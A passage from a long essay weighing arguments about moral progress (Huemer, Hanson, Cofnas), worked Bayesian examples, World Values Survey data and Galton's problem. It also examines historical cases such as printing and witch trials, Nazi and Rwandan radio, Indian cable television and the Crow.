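First, beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most information. Huemer says that liberalization has sped up over the last two centuries, so he needs people to have thought more or experienced more in that time. That is fairly easy to support, since far more people can now read and compare their lives with those of strangers. Second, people who know roughly what the rest of the world believes should learn much more from everyone else than from their own experience. Moral learning might then explain changes in the world's average opinion, but it could hardly explain why Swedes and Nigerians disagree. But this assumes that people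 learn rationally, and real people often ignore what foreigners think, even about plain matters of fact.

Hanson's third objection is that rational learners can't expect their own beliefs to follow a trend. If you expect to be more convinced of something next year, you already have a reason to be more convinced now.

Suppose the people of a village think there is a probability of 0.2 that children learn better without beatings. They let one teacher put away the cane for a year and see how the pupils do. Such a trial goes well 80 percent of the time if the claim is true, and 40 percent of the time if it is false. So the overall chance of a good result is

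0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

After a good result, the villagers should raise their probability to 0.16 / 0.48, or about 0.33. After a bad result, they should lower it to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. Before the trial, their expected probability afterwards is therefore

0.48 × 0.333 + 0.52 × 0.077 = 0.20,

which is exactly where they started.

But suppose a historian knows that the claim is true. She gives a good result a chance of 0.8, so she expects the villagers to end up at

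0.8 × 0.333 + 0.2 × 0.077 ≈ 0.28.

If the claim is false, the corresponding figure is about 0.18. The difference grows as the villagers hold more trials:

| Independent trials | Expected probability if the claim is true | Expected probability if it is false | What the villagers themselves expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

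Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove in general that, whatever the truth is, the average probability a rational learner gives it after seeing the evidence is never lower than the probability she gave it before. The rise can be very slow. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five, rather than one time in six like a fair die. If it is loaded, the probability she can be expected to give to that after one throw is only about 10.06 percent.

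Huemer can accept Hanson's mathematics. If liberal views are true, we would expect them to gain ground on average, even though the people who came to hold them could not have forecast the change. He has more trouble explaining why the trend was so steady. Someone in 1900 who had noticed two centuries of liberalization, and took it for learning, could have forecast more of it. A rational person in her position would have adopted the views she expected her grandchildren to hold. Huemer has to answer that people don't do this, because their culture lets them take only small steps. That is surely right about people. But if habit slows everyone down, the trend will be steady whatever causes it.

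The villagers could also be wrong about their evidence. Suppose the claim about beatings is false, but the man who reports the results is fond of it, so 80 percent of his reports are favorable anyway. If the villagers trust him and reason as before, their average confidence will rise to 0.28, 0.56 and 0.76, exactly as if the claim were true. The rise alone doesn't show whether they are learning or being misled, so we would have to check how the man wrote his reports. The same is true of a society that becomes steadily more convinced of its own decline, where we would have to check the source of its evidence.

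### Wealth and powerful neighbors

Hanson thinks wealth explains the trends better than moral learning does. Researchers who compare nations' values find that one of the two main factors on which nations differ correlates closely with wealth. Nations score higher on it as they grow richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a sudden jump in the factor. Hanson says this factor covers many of the values on Huemer's list. He thinks wealth is mostly the cause of the factor, as it is of roads and televisions.

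Huemer considered the idea that genes make people liberal when they are secure. He objected that the aristocrats of the past were secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. But a society's wealth can have effects that a person's own wealth doesn't. Hanson gives the example that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine, while richer people within a society spend a smaller share. Huemer also doubted that evolution could have prepared people for prosperity they had never known. Alexander's skeptical speaker replies that we don't need a specific gene to take a plane when we are in a hurry or a bus when we are short of money.

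She suggests several ways wealth or technology might have caused the shared trends. When sex could give people an incurable disease, communities had a strong reason to shun promiscuous people, and penicillin removed much of that reason. Cotton gave Southern planters a motive to believe in slavery that farmers further north never had. She expects people to quickly come to respect animals once someone invents a lab-grown burger.

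The cotton story comes close to supporting liberal values, because a planter's stake in slavery made him a poor judge of it. If wealth frees people from such interests, their opinions on slavery deserve more trust. But rich societies also have conveniences to defend, such as cheap meat, and the burger joke is aimed at the modern people who eat it. Alexander's speaker adds that some modern values might also fade if the problems behind them went away. Wealth seems to remove some biases and create others, so we have to assess each value separately.

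Countries also copy one another, sometimes under pressure. Alexander's speaker observes that important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, yet nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. She thinks India's parliament and bill of rights likewise came partly from British influence. Huemer lists the years in which 49 countries abolished slavery, but in the nineteenth century the British navy stopped slave ships and British diplomats pressed other governments into treaties against the trade. Far fewer than 49 countries therefore discovered independently that slavery was wrong. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War, much of the world might have come to share very different values, and its historians could have cited that agreement as evidence of moral progress.

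*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) reports the philosopher Jeroen Hopster's argument that we should expect societies to develop a shared outlook even if nobody forces them to, because they trade, exchange information and depend on one another, and because people tend to conform. Many societies also went through the same world wars and adopted similar ways of life. On this view, it is partly an accident that the shared outlook is liberal. The record also looks less like convergence when we consider all of it. The twentieth century brought votes for women, but also genocides and totalitarian governments, and several democracies have since become less free. Huemer could call these setbacks, but he would then need to say how many his theory can allow.

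### Cofnas on self-interest and empathy

Cofnas argues that societies moved in a liberal direction because most people have always wanted liberal treatment for themselves. They dislike being bullied, robbed and killed. Rulers with armies could ignore them for a long time, but whenever majorities gained some power, they tended to use it to protect themselves.

Success then spread in two ways. First, one group's victory encouraged other groups to make similar demands. The American colonists declared that all men were created equal while many of them owned slaves, which suggests to Cofnas that they were thinking of their own treatment and had not discovered a truth about everybody. He sees no reason to think later groups who demanded equality were any different. Second, as policing improved and life became more peaceful, people grew more sensitive to violence and readier to sympathize with one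 another. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* awakened sympathy for enslaved people, as she intended.

He concludes that neither cause tracks objective moral truth. Which self-interested group prevails depends on who has the power. Empathy evolved because it helped animals look after their young and cooperate with partners who would return the favor. Since we can explain the trend without mentioning moral facts, he says, convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its rivals. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

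This is a strong answer to Huemer, partly because it also explains where the trend stops. It would be odd for people who were discovering that everyone matters equally to stop at their country's border. But if they were mainly securing good treatment for themselves and sympathizing with those nearby, we would expect equality among citizens and much less concern for foreigners. Cofnas finds this pattern. The United States spends less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 percent thought it spent too much and 6 percent too little. Huemer would say that the bias toward compatriots is merely taking longer to overcome. Concern for animals somewhat supports his view, since it has grown even though animals can't organize to demand better treatment, but Cofnas can attribute that growth to empathy.

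But a change can be an improvement even if we can explain it without appealing to moral facts. A man who runs away from a plantation is pursuing his own interest, and he also knows better than anyone what slavery does to him. If our standard is that a society should consider the interests of everyone it affects, a process that lets more and more people insist on their interests has some tendency to satisfy it. Empathy also helps us notice that someone is in pain. Neither fact shows that the standard is correct, and both self-interest and empathy can mislead us. Self-interest leads a majority to overlook small minorities, and sympathy for one photogenic victim can make a crowd cruel to the man accused of hurting her.

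### Forty years of survey answers

All these explanations assume that moral opinions have converged, which Hanson doubts. To converge is to become less varied, and he isn't sure that the world's moral opinions vary less than they did thousands of years ago. He thinks we have mistaken change for convergence.

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults since 1981. Its first seven rounds, which ended in 2022, all included the same 40 questions about values. Seventy-six countries took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents among them. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, which is evidence against a general convergence in values.

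Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their averages, grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94 percent on prostitution, by 61 percent on euthanasia and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

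The separation doesn't seem to result from a change in which countries were included. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further from the world's median in both later decades than in the first. The 2000s and 2010s did not clearly differ, so the separation may have slowed.

*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, a post on a Springer Nature website for researchers, contrasts these findings with what it calls the radiation model, in which modern life affects any culture exposed to it in much the same way. The figures also count against the simplest version of Hanson's wealth story. Canada and Hong Kong both had a GDP of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.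 Hong Kong's 1997 handover from British to Chinese rule may have mattered. Still, countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period, so wealth isn't irrelevant.

Living in the same rich country doesn't reliably make people's opinions converge either. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, opinions on political issues became more polarized between 1988 and 2024.

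The findings damage Huemer's argument less than they might seem to. Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew because one moved further. If one society rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in forty years while another rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, the gap between them grows from nothing to 0.5, and it will close again if the second society follows later. Forty years is also a short part of a trend that Huemer thinks has lasted for millennia. The countries diverged most on questions about sex, death and family life. The survey began after nearly every government had outlawed slavery, so it could not record any convergence on that issue.

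On the questions where the gap grew most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed. If Huemer treats this as a delay, the present spread of opinion is no evidence for his theory, and he should say how long the delay could last before it became evidence against it. Someone who thinks the West has become corrupt can likewise say that Asia and Africa are holding out for the moment, but she should also say how long that explanation could hold before the evidence counted against her view.

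Sauer rejects Huemer's argument for a different reason. He thinks there is no convergence to explain, because people in all cultures and periods have largely agreed about morality. This is compatible with the surveys, since people who disagree about divorce may all think it wrong to betray a friend. On such broad questions, perhaps little has changed since 1450 and there is no trend to explain. But Huemer's evidence comes from narrower questions, such as who may vote and whom a court may torture.

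### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among several hundred peoples. Certain pairs of customs occurred together more often than chance would allow, and he inferred that one had led to the other. Francis Galton asked how many of the peoples had arrived at their customs independently. If twenty tribes had copied a pair of customs from the same neighbor, Tylor had counted one case twenty times.

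Galton's problem, that societies which influence each other are not independent cases, affects every argument from shared trends. Suppose ten societies are drifting, each equally likely to become more or less tolerant over a century. If they are independent, all ten will move the same way about once in 512 centuries, and a historian who saw this would rightly suspect that something was pushing them. If five of them copy one leader and five copy another, all ten will move the same way half the time.

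Statisticians have a formula for milder cases. If the changes in every pair of countries have a correlation of ρ, then n countries tell us as much about the average trend as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 76 countries and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. The figure of 0.3 is invented, but real countries are far from independent. In the World Values Survey, the link between living close together and having similar values roughly doubled in strength between the first round and the seventh. Whole regions seem to be moving together, so each additional country in a region adds less to what we know.

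Researchers can sometimes correct for this. The finding that countries' values have grown apart remains after an adjustment for the influence of neighbors. But the correction fails when contact between societies is the change we want to judge. Suppose fifty countries opened their ports and all became more tolerant of foreign religions. If they influenced one another, their agreement may count as only one case. Excluding every country that was influenced by others would exclude every country that had contact. A critic who blames contact for making fifty countries greedy faces the same difficulty, since the greed may have spread from one of them.

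Peoples who had little contact with one another are the nearest thing to independent cases. According to Cofnas, every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, from the Amazon to the Australian outback, prevented any man from giving orders to another and made hunters share the meat of large animals. He thinks early humans lived under domineering alpha males, much as chimpanzees do, until the other men banded together against them. This is impressive evidence that something about foraging life leads people toward equality, at least among men. But the same societies were often merciless to outsiders. In one set of twentieth-century studies that Cofnas cites, war caused between 8 and 59 percent of men's deaths.

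People then took up farming in several parts of the world that had no contact with one another, and as their settlements grew they built hierarchies and taught that these were just. Cofnas thinks that hierarchical societies spread because they could field armies, and that most of their members did not want to live that way. An observer who applied Schwitzgebel's test three thousand years ago would have found that societies with different starting points had come to respect rank, and that this respect was extremely hard to abandon. She would have been right to conclude that this was more than drift, but the people at the bottom could have given her good reasons not to call it progress.

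## Print, broadcasting and cultural contact as test cases

Farming changed people's values over thousands of years, mostly before anyone could write down what they thought of the change. Printing, broadcasting and contact between distant peoples left more evidence, including some record of what people said at the time. For a few of these changes, researchers have estimated how large the effect was. These upheavals are also the ones optimists usually have in mind when they say human values survived.

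### A monk who praised copying by hand

In 1492, about forty years after Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the nearby Benedictine monastery of Sponheim, finished a treatise in praise of copying books by hand. His practical arguments, according to Wondermark's *True Stuff*, were that paper would not last as long as parchment and that printed books were few, ugly and hard to find. But he cared most about what copying did for the copyist. He thought no manual work suited a monk better than writing out sacred texts, because it was a form of devotion, and a monastery that bought a printed psalter gave up weeks of it.

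Brann explains in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* that Trithemius ranked copying above printing in many respects but on balance considered printing a divinely inspired help. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* adds that he used printing to expand his abbey's library. A Mainz printer published the treatise itself in 1494.

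This makes him an unusually good witness, because he knew life before and after printing, said what would be lost, and still favored the change. But he could weigh only the harms he recognized as harms. In a treatise against witches written in 1508, he complained that too few judges were pursuing them, so he probably would not have counted the spread of witch-hunting manuals among the harms of printing.

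Printing also made a trained memory less useful. Medieval students learned to remember what they read by placing it in imagined locations, such as the rooms of a building. Thomas Aquinas treated memory as part of the virtue of prudence, so a good memory was a mark of character as well as a useful skill. *The lost art of memory*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay on the historian Frances Yates, describes the loss of a capacity for recall. Homeric bards could remember some 30,000 lines of verse, but hardly anyone needed to after printing and mass literacy.

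The historian Mary Carruthers, whom textsavvy quotes in *Frances Yates Killed Memory*, thinks Yates misunderstood the art of memory. Carruthers places it among the "arts of thinking" and says its purpose was to help a speaker compose what he was going to say, if necessary on the spot. Most people would accept losing some recall in exchange for books, since a shelf of books holds more than a bard does, but books can't replace that help with composing. People who have never trained their memories this way are also badly placed to judge how much it was worth.

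The decline of memorization is better established than its cause. Printers kept producing memory manuals for a long time, including one by Giordano Bruno in 1582. Schooling and cheap paper spread along with print, and historians can't test the memories of people in towns with and without a printer. In China, printed books were common by the eleventh century, yet candidates for the civil service kept learning the classics by heart until the government abolished the examinations in 1905. This suggests that printing doesn't end memorization by itself, and that what a society rewards matters as much as its technology.

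### The witch-hunters' handbook

An essay in The India Forum (2025) is much harsher on early printing. It describes the first three and a half centuries of print capitalism as "the brutal suppression of global wisdom and freedom," with the witch trials as a leading example. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and had about half of them killed.

People had believed in witches for centuries, and medieval authorities had mostly left suspected witches alone. In the fifteenth century some theologians developed a new theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer turned it into a handbook, *Malleus Maleficarum*, in 1487. He told judges to accept hearsay and use torture, and he urged town magistrates to hold trials rather than leave the work to the Church. Printers had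 issued 28 editions by 1650, when most books of the period had only one.

Plenty of people objected, some of them also in print. The bishop of Brixen had already stopped Kramer's trials in Innsbruck and told him to leave town, and Kramer promoted his book partly as a reproach to churchmen like the bishop. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer published a book arguing that many supposed witches were sick or deluded old women. Johannes Junius, a mayor of Bamberg, wrote to his daughter from prison in 1628 that he was innocent and had confessed because of the torture. Three years later the Jesuit Friedrich Spee anonymously published an attack on the trials, arguing that torture could make anybody confess to witchcraft.

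Sociologists who studied 553 Central European cities found what they call a modest association between new editions of such manuals and a city's first trial. The India Forum overstates this when it cites the research as showing a sharp rise in trials whenever new editions appeared. The sociologists allowed for religious war, bad weather, types of city government and trade links. On average, about 1.1 editions of the *Malleus* had appeared in the preceding decade. When the figure was 2.8, the odds of a first trial were about 30 percent higher. Only about a quarter of the cities ever held a trial, so the chance of a first trial in any one year was roughly 1 in 1,000, and a 30 percent increase raises it to 1.3 in 1,000.

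Another problem is that the measure, a count of recent editions, was the same for every city in any given year, and being closer to a place that printed the book made no detectable difference. The evidence is therefore only about timing, so anything else spreading through Europe in the same decades could account for part of the pattern. The sociologists reasonably reply that books travel easily. They also considered whether printers were supplying places that already wanted to burn witches. Only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. This counts against local demand as the explanation, but demand across the wider region remains possible. Nearby trials and strong trade connections had clearer effects. Councils seem to have learned from the handbook and then waited to see what their neighbors did.

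However much print contributed to it, the new attitude to witches fails by the standards of the people who adopted it. Kramer wanted judges to punish people who had harmed their neighbors with the devil's help. There were no such people, so the courts killed about 45,000 people for things they had not done. Kramer's readers agreed that killing the innocent was wrong. As with Taylor's example of torture and the cosmic order, this argument depends on a fact about the world, and someone who still believes in pacts with the devil will reject it.

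But the India Forum essay applies that verdict to printing as a whole, when it covers only one change that printing contributed to. An enthusiast for printing who cites only vaccines and scientific journals makes the same mistake.

### German radio under two governments

Radio is easier to study, because its signal reaches one village and misses the next for reasons that have little to do with what the villagers believe. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) also benefits from two abrupt changes in the content of German broadcasts. Until 1929 the stations carried music, lectures and weather. Then the government added political news that favored the Weimar Republic, and gave the Nazis and Communists no airtime. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, and within days the Nazis were using the same transmitters to campaign for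 him.

The five economists calculated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception. They estimated that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the party won 43.9 percent, and they estimated that it would have won only 41.0 without radio. The difference was about a quarter of the party's gain since November. Radio had no effect on outcomes from before the political broadcasts began, which makes it less likely that places with good reception simply had different politics.

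Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken or used power as they did without radio. Some historians think boasts like this have misled other historians ever since. An effect of 2.9 points in five weeks is large for election research, but it is well short of what Goebbels claimed. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

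A vote is also a poor measure of values. Someone who switched to the Nazis that March may have thought Hitler would win anyway, or would get him a job, while his values stayed the same. Later behavior is better evidence. Adena and colleagues found that exposure to Nazi radio increased the number of open antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them.

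These effects depended heavily on what listeners already thought. Propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community and little such history, it backfired, and a stronger signal led to fewer letters and deportations. Adena and colleagues infer that at least some of the effect was persuasion. If listeners had learned from the broadcasts only that nobody would punish them for attacking Jews, hostility should not have fallen anywhere. The finding also suggests that a new medium can leave old local values in place for a long time and make them more dangerous.

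### Hate radio in Rwanda

From April to July 1994, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The popular radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge can block a signal to one village while its neighbor receives it clearly. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used these differences in reception to estimate how the broadcasts affected participation in the killing. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in each village, which came to about 509,000 in total. He attributed the participation of about 51,000 of them, or 10 percent, to RTLM. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, had no effect.

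Much of the effect was indirect. The broadcasts added about 6,000 militia perpetrators in the villages that could hear them and about 16,000 more through neighboring villages. This fits what the killers said. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators chosen at random from 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. They may have lied, but few blamed the radio even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

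Straus adds that most of the killing happened in April, while the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onward. He concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect, mainly by emboldening hardliners and showing everyone else who was in charge. His account and the 10 percent estimate conflict less than they seem to, because a farmer whom a militia leader recruited at a bar would truthfully say that the radio had nothing to do with it, even if the leader had been listening to it.

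Gordon Danning challenged the estimate itself and summarized his case in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech organization. He points out that reception differs from listening, because Rwandans often listened in groups and went to the parts of a village where the signal was good. One militia member used to listen to a radio on the roof of his shop, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. Danning also removed radio reception from the statistical model and found that the model predicted the violence in each area almost as well without it.

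The first objection is good, though errors in measuring who listened could have made the effect look either too large or too small. The second is weaker than it sounds. If radio caused a tenth of the violence while local leaders, land disputes and the front line caused most of the differences between villages, leaving radio out would barely affect the predictions. So 10 percent remains a reasonable estimate, though not a very reliable one.

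It is harder to say whether RTLM changed anyone's values. The men in Straus's survey said they had joined the killing out of fear of other Hutus, fear of the rebel army, obedience, revenge or a wish for their neighbors' land. A man who killed because a mob threatened him may have believed throughout that it was murder, which would mean his values had not changed.

A later experiment found a similar gap between norms and beliefs in a much happier setting. Some Rwandans spent a year listening to a radio soap opera about two fictional communities overcoming prejudice and violence, while a control group listened to one about health. In *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported that the first group changed its behavior and its sense of what other people considered normal on matters such as intermarriage, trust and open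 dissent. But the program did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, and she concluded that people who want to reduce prejudice should prioritize communicating norms over changing beliefs.

### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2007) found what looks like the opposite of RTLM's effect. They used annual interviews with 2,700 households in 180 places in India from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of these places for the first time during those years, so they could compare the same women's answers before and after it arrived. Afterwards, women said they had more say in household decisions, found beatings less acceptable and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of schooling.

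Interviewers described six situations, such as a wife cooking badly or neglecting the children, and asked women whether a husband would be justified in hitting his wife in each. Cable television reduced the number of situations in which women said yes by an average of 0.16, equivalent to about one woman in six saying yes to one fewer situation.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the original data but found reasons to trust them less. A third of the drop in acceptance came from a single question. Jensen and Oster had described it as being about a wife whose parents failed to give money or jewelry, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without this question, the effect fell to 0.11 and was only marginally significant. Cable also did not change the proportion of women who rejected beating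 in every situation, and it had almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54 percent of the sample. The findings on women's autonomy, such as whether they needed permission to go to market, held up better. But with only 21 places getting cable during the survey, chance could easily have produced some of the results.

We can't tell from these data whether husbands hit their wives less. Women who watched programs about city families may also have learned what educated people say to interviewers without changing their minds. If they did change their minds, they did so within a year and mostly through entertainment, which is not how most philosophers picture moral learning. A mother-in-law who thought cable had made young wives disrespectful could cite the same figures as evidence of corruption.

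Economists used much the same method to study Germany and India, comparing places as a broadcast signal arrived or its content changed. In both countries, people moved somewhat toward what was broadcast. The statistics can't show that one change was better than the other. We can say that a woman whose husband beats her for burning the rice is hurt for no good reason, and this would be just as true if every soap opera had presented such beatings as justified.

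### The Crow after the buffalo

Contact between peoples can change values more thoroughly than any broadcast, and the philosopher Jonathan Lear examined an extreme case in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow lived by hunting buffalo on the northern Plains and defended their hunting grounds against the Sioux and others. In battle, a warrior might plant a decorated stick in the ground as a pledge to die rather than retreat past it. Men won honor by such acts, women honored the fighters, and parents raised their sons to be warriors.

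By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the United States government had ended fighting between tribes. Decades later the Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, but he stopped at this point. He said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened." Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Government officials described the same years as progress toward civilization.

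A great deal did happen to Plenty Coups afterward. He farmed, ran a store and went to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear asks what his remark would mean if it were true, and suggests that things had stopped happening in the sense that mattered to the Crow. A man could still push a stick into the earth, but he could no longer plant it as a warrior did, because there was no battle and no ground to hold. No one today can become a Roman consul, however ambitious they are. Within a few years, nearly everything worth being had become impossible for the Crow in the same way. They still admired courage, but they had lost the activities that defined a courageous act.

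Plenty Coups had one resource from the old life, a dream from his boyhood. In it, the buffalo vanished and a storm knocked down every tree except the one where the chickadee lived. The Crow associated the chickadee with listening and learning from others, and the elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the Plains and that the Crow should survive by paying attention. Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope, because Plenty Coups trusted that some good life would be possible even though he couldn't say what it would be like. He later urged young Crow to get an education, and Lear argues that this took a new kind of courage that grew out of the old one.

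This is a hopeful reading, and the evidence for it is thin. Plenty Coups's words reached Linderman through interpreters and sign language, and Lear says he is exploring what the chief might have meant. There is also no comparison group, and hunger, disease, the loss of land and government pressure all arrived together, so nobody can separate the effect of contact with other values from the effect of conquest. The Crow chiefs also allied with the United States army against the Sioux, and many Sioux would have called that a betrayal rather than wisdom.

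### Applying the tests

The table applies four tests to each change: whether the old and new values lead to the same verdict, whether the change solved problems, how it came about, and whether societies arrived at it independently.

| Change | Old and new values | Problems solved | Process | Independent convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less copying and memory training after printing | No verdict | Gain: books became plentiful | Mostly free choice | Against: Chinese candidates kept memorizing |
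| Witch-hunting | Loss by both, if witches had no pact with the devil | Loss: the threat was imaginary | Bad: torture and hearsay | No verdict: cities copied one another |
| Support for the Nazis after 1933 | No verdict if committed Nazis are among the judges | Loss, if the victims' problems count | Bad: one party controlled the radio | No verdict: a single state |
| Participation in the Rwandan genocide | No verdict: many killers may have kept their values | Loss, if the victims' problems count | Bad: threats and lies | No verdict: a single state |
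| Indian women's attitudes after cable | No verdict: wives and elders may disagree | No verdict: nobody measured beatings | No verdict: free viewing, little argument | No verdict: villages saw the same channels |
| Crow ideals after the buffalo | No verdict | Partial gain: people had something to aim at again | Bad conquest, careful response | No verdict: neighbors faced the same conqueror |

The two-standard method works worst in the cases most readers are sure about, because a convinced Nazi can block a verdict of corruption just as the ruler's contented subjects could. Convergence is nearly useless as a test for mass media, because a thousand villages that agree may all be listening to one station, which is an instance of Galton's problem.

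The four "no verdicts" on cable television mean that Jensen and Oster's data would look much the same whether a reader approved or disapproved of the change, not that the change was neutral. A later survey could fill two of the gaps by asking about actual beatings and by asking older women who had lived with and without cable what they thought had been gained or lost.

### What "no collapse" leaves out

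The claim that human values came through all this without collapsing is about humanity as a whole. One people's way of valuing can collapse while the average hardly changes. There were only a few thousand Crow in the 1880s, so a worldwide survey of values, had there been one, would not have detected what Pretty Shield described. Bamberg, a small city, would also have had little effect on the average.

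Local disasters also tend to end differently from global ones, because outsiders who don't share the local mania can intervene. The trials in Bamberg stopped after the emperor's court put pressure on the prince-bishop and a Swedish army approached. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi state, and a rebel army ended the genocide in Rwanda. A society that went wrong everywhere at once would have no outsiders, so we can't infer from these recoveries that it would also recover.

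How long a change lasted also matters. Europeans took about three centuries to give up witch trials. The Crow stopped holding their Sun Dance in the 1870s and took up a Shoshone version of it in 1941, so a practice may return in a different form after its original performers have died. Attitudes can also change as quickly as what is broadcast. German radio turned voters away from the Nazis in 1930 and toward them in 1933, though those voters' deep values may have stayed the same. None of the researchers who studied these media followed the same individuals for more than three years, so a measured change in attitudes may have faded before a society could pass it on to its children. This applies equally to Indian women's rejection of beatings and to Germans' letters to *Der Stürmer*.

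The record also overrepresents communities whose values survived. Suppose a thousand communities go through five upheavals, and each upheaval ruins the values of one remaining community in ten, whose members then scatter or join their neighbors. About 590 communities will be left, and each can truthfully say that its values survived five upheavals. A historian who interviews them all will hear of about 2,950 survivals and no collapses, even though each upheaval carried a one-in-ten risk.

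The Beothuk of Newfoundland are a real example. Shanawdithit, the last member of her people known to the colonists, died in St. John's in 1829. Much of what we know about how the Beothuk lived comes from drawings she made in her last months, but we can learn very little from them about what her people admired or were ashamed of. Plenty Coups could say that something had ended for the Crow, but most vanished peoples had nobody who could tell a stranger what they had lost.

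Some lost ways of life deserved to disappear. A community of raiders that broke up and left no heirs may have been a loss only to the raiders, so we can't count every such loss as evidence of decline. Survivorship can also make the past look better than it was. Monks recopied the books they admired and sold others to bookbinders as scrap, so a critic who compares a medieval library with a modern newsstand is comparing what people chose to keep for five hundred years with everything published this week.
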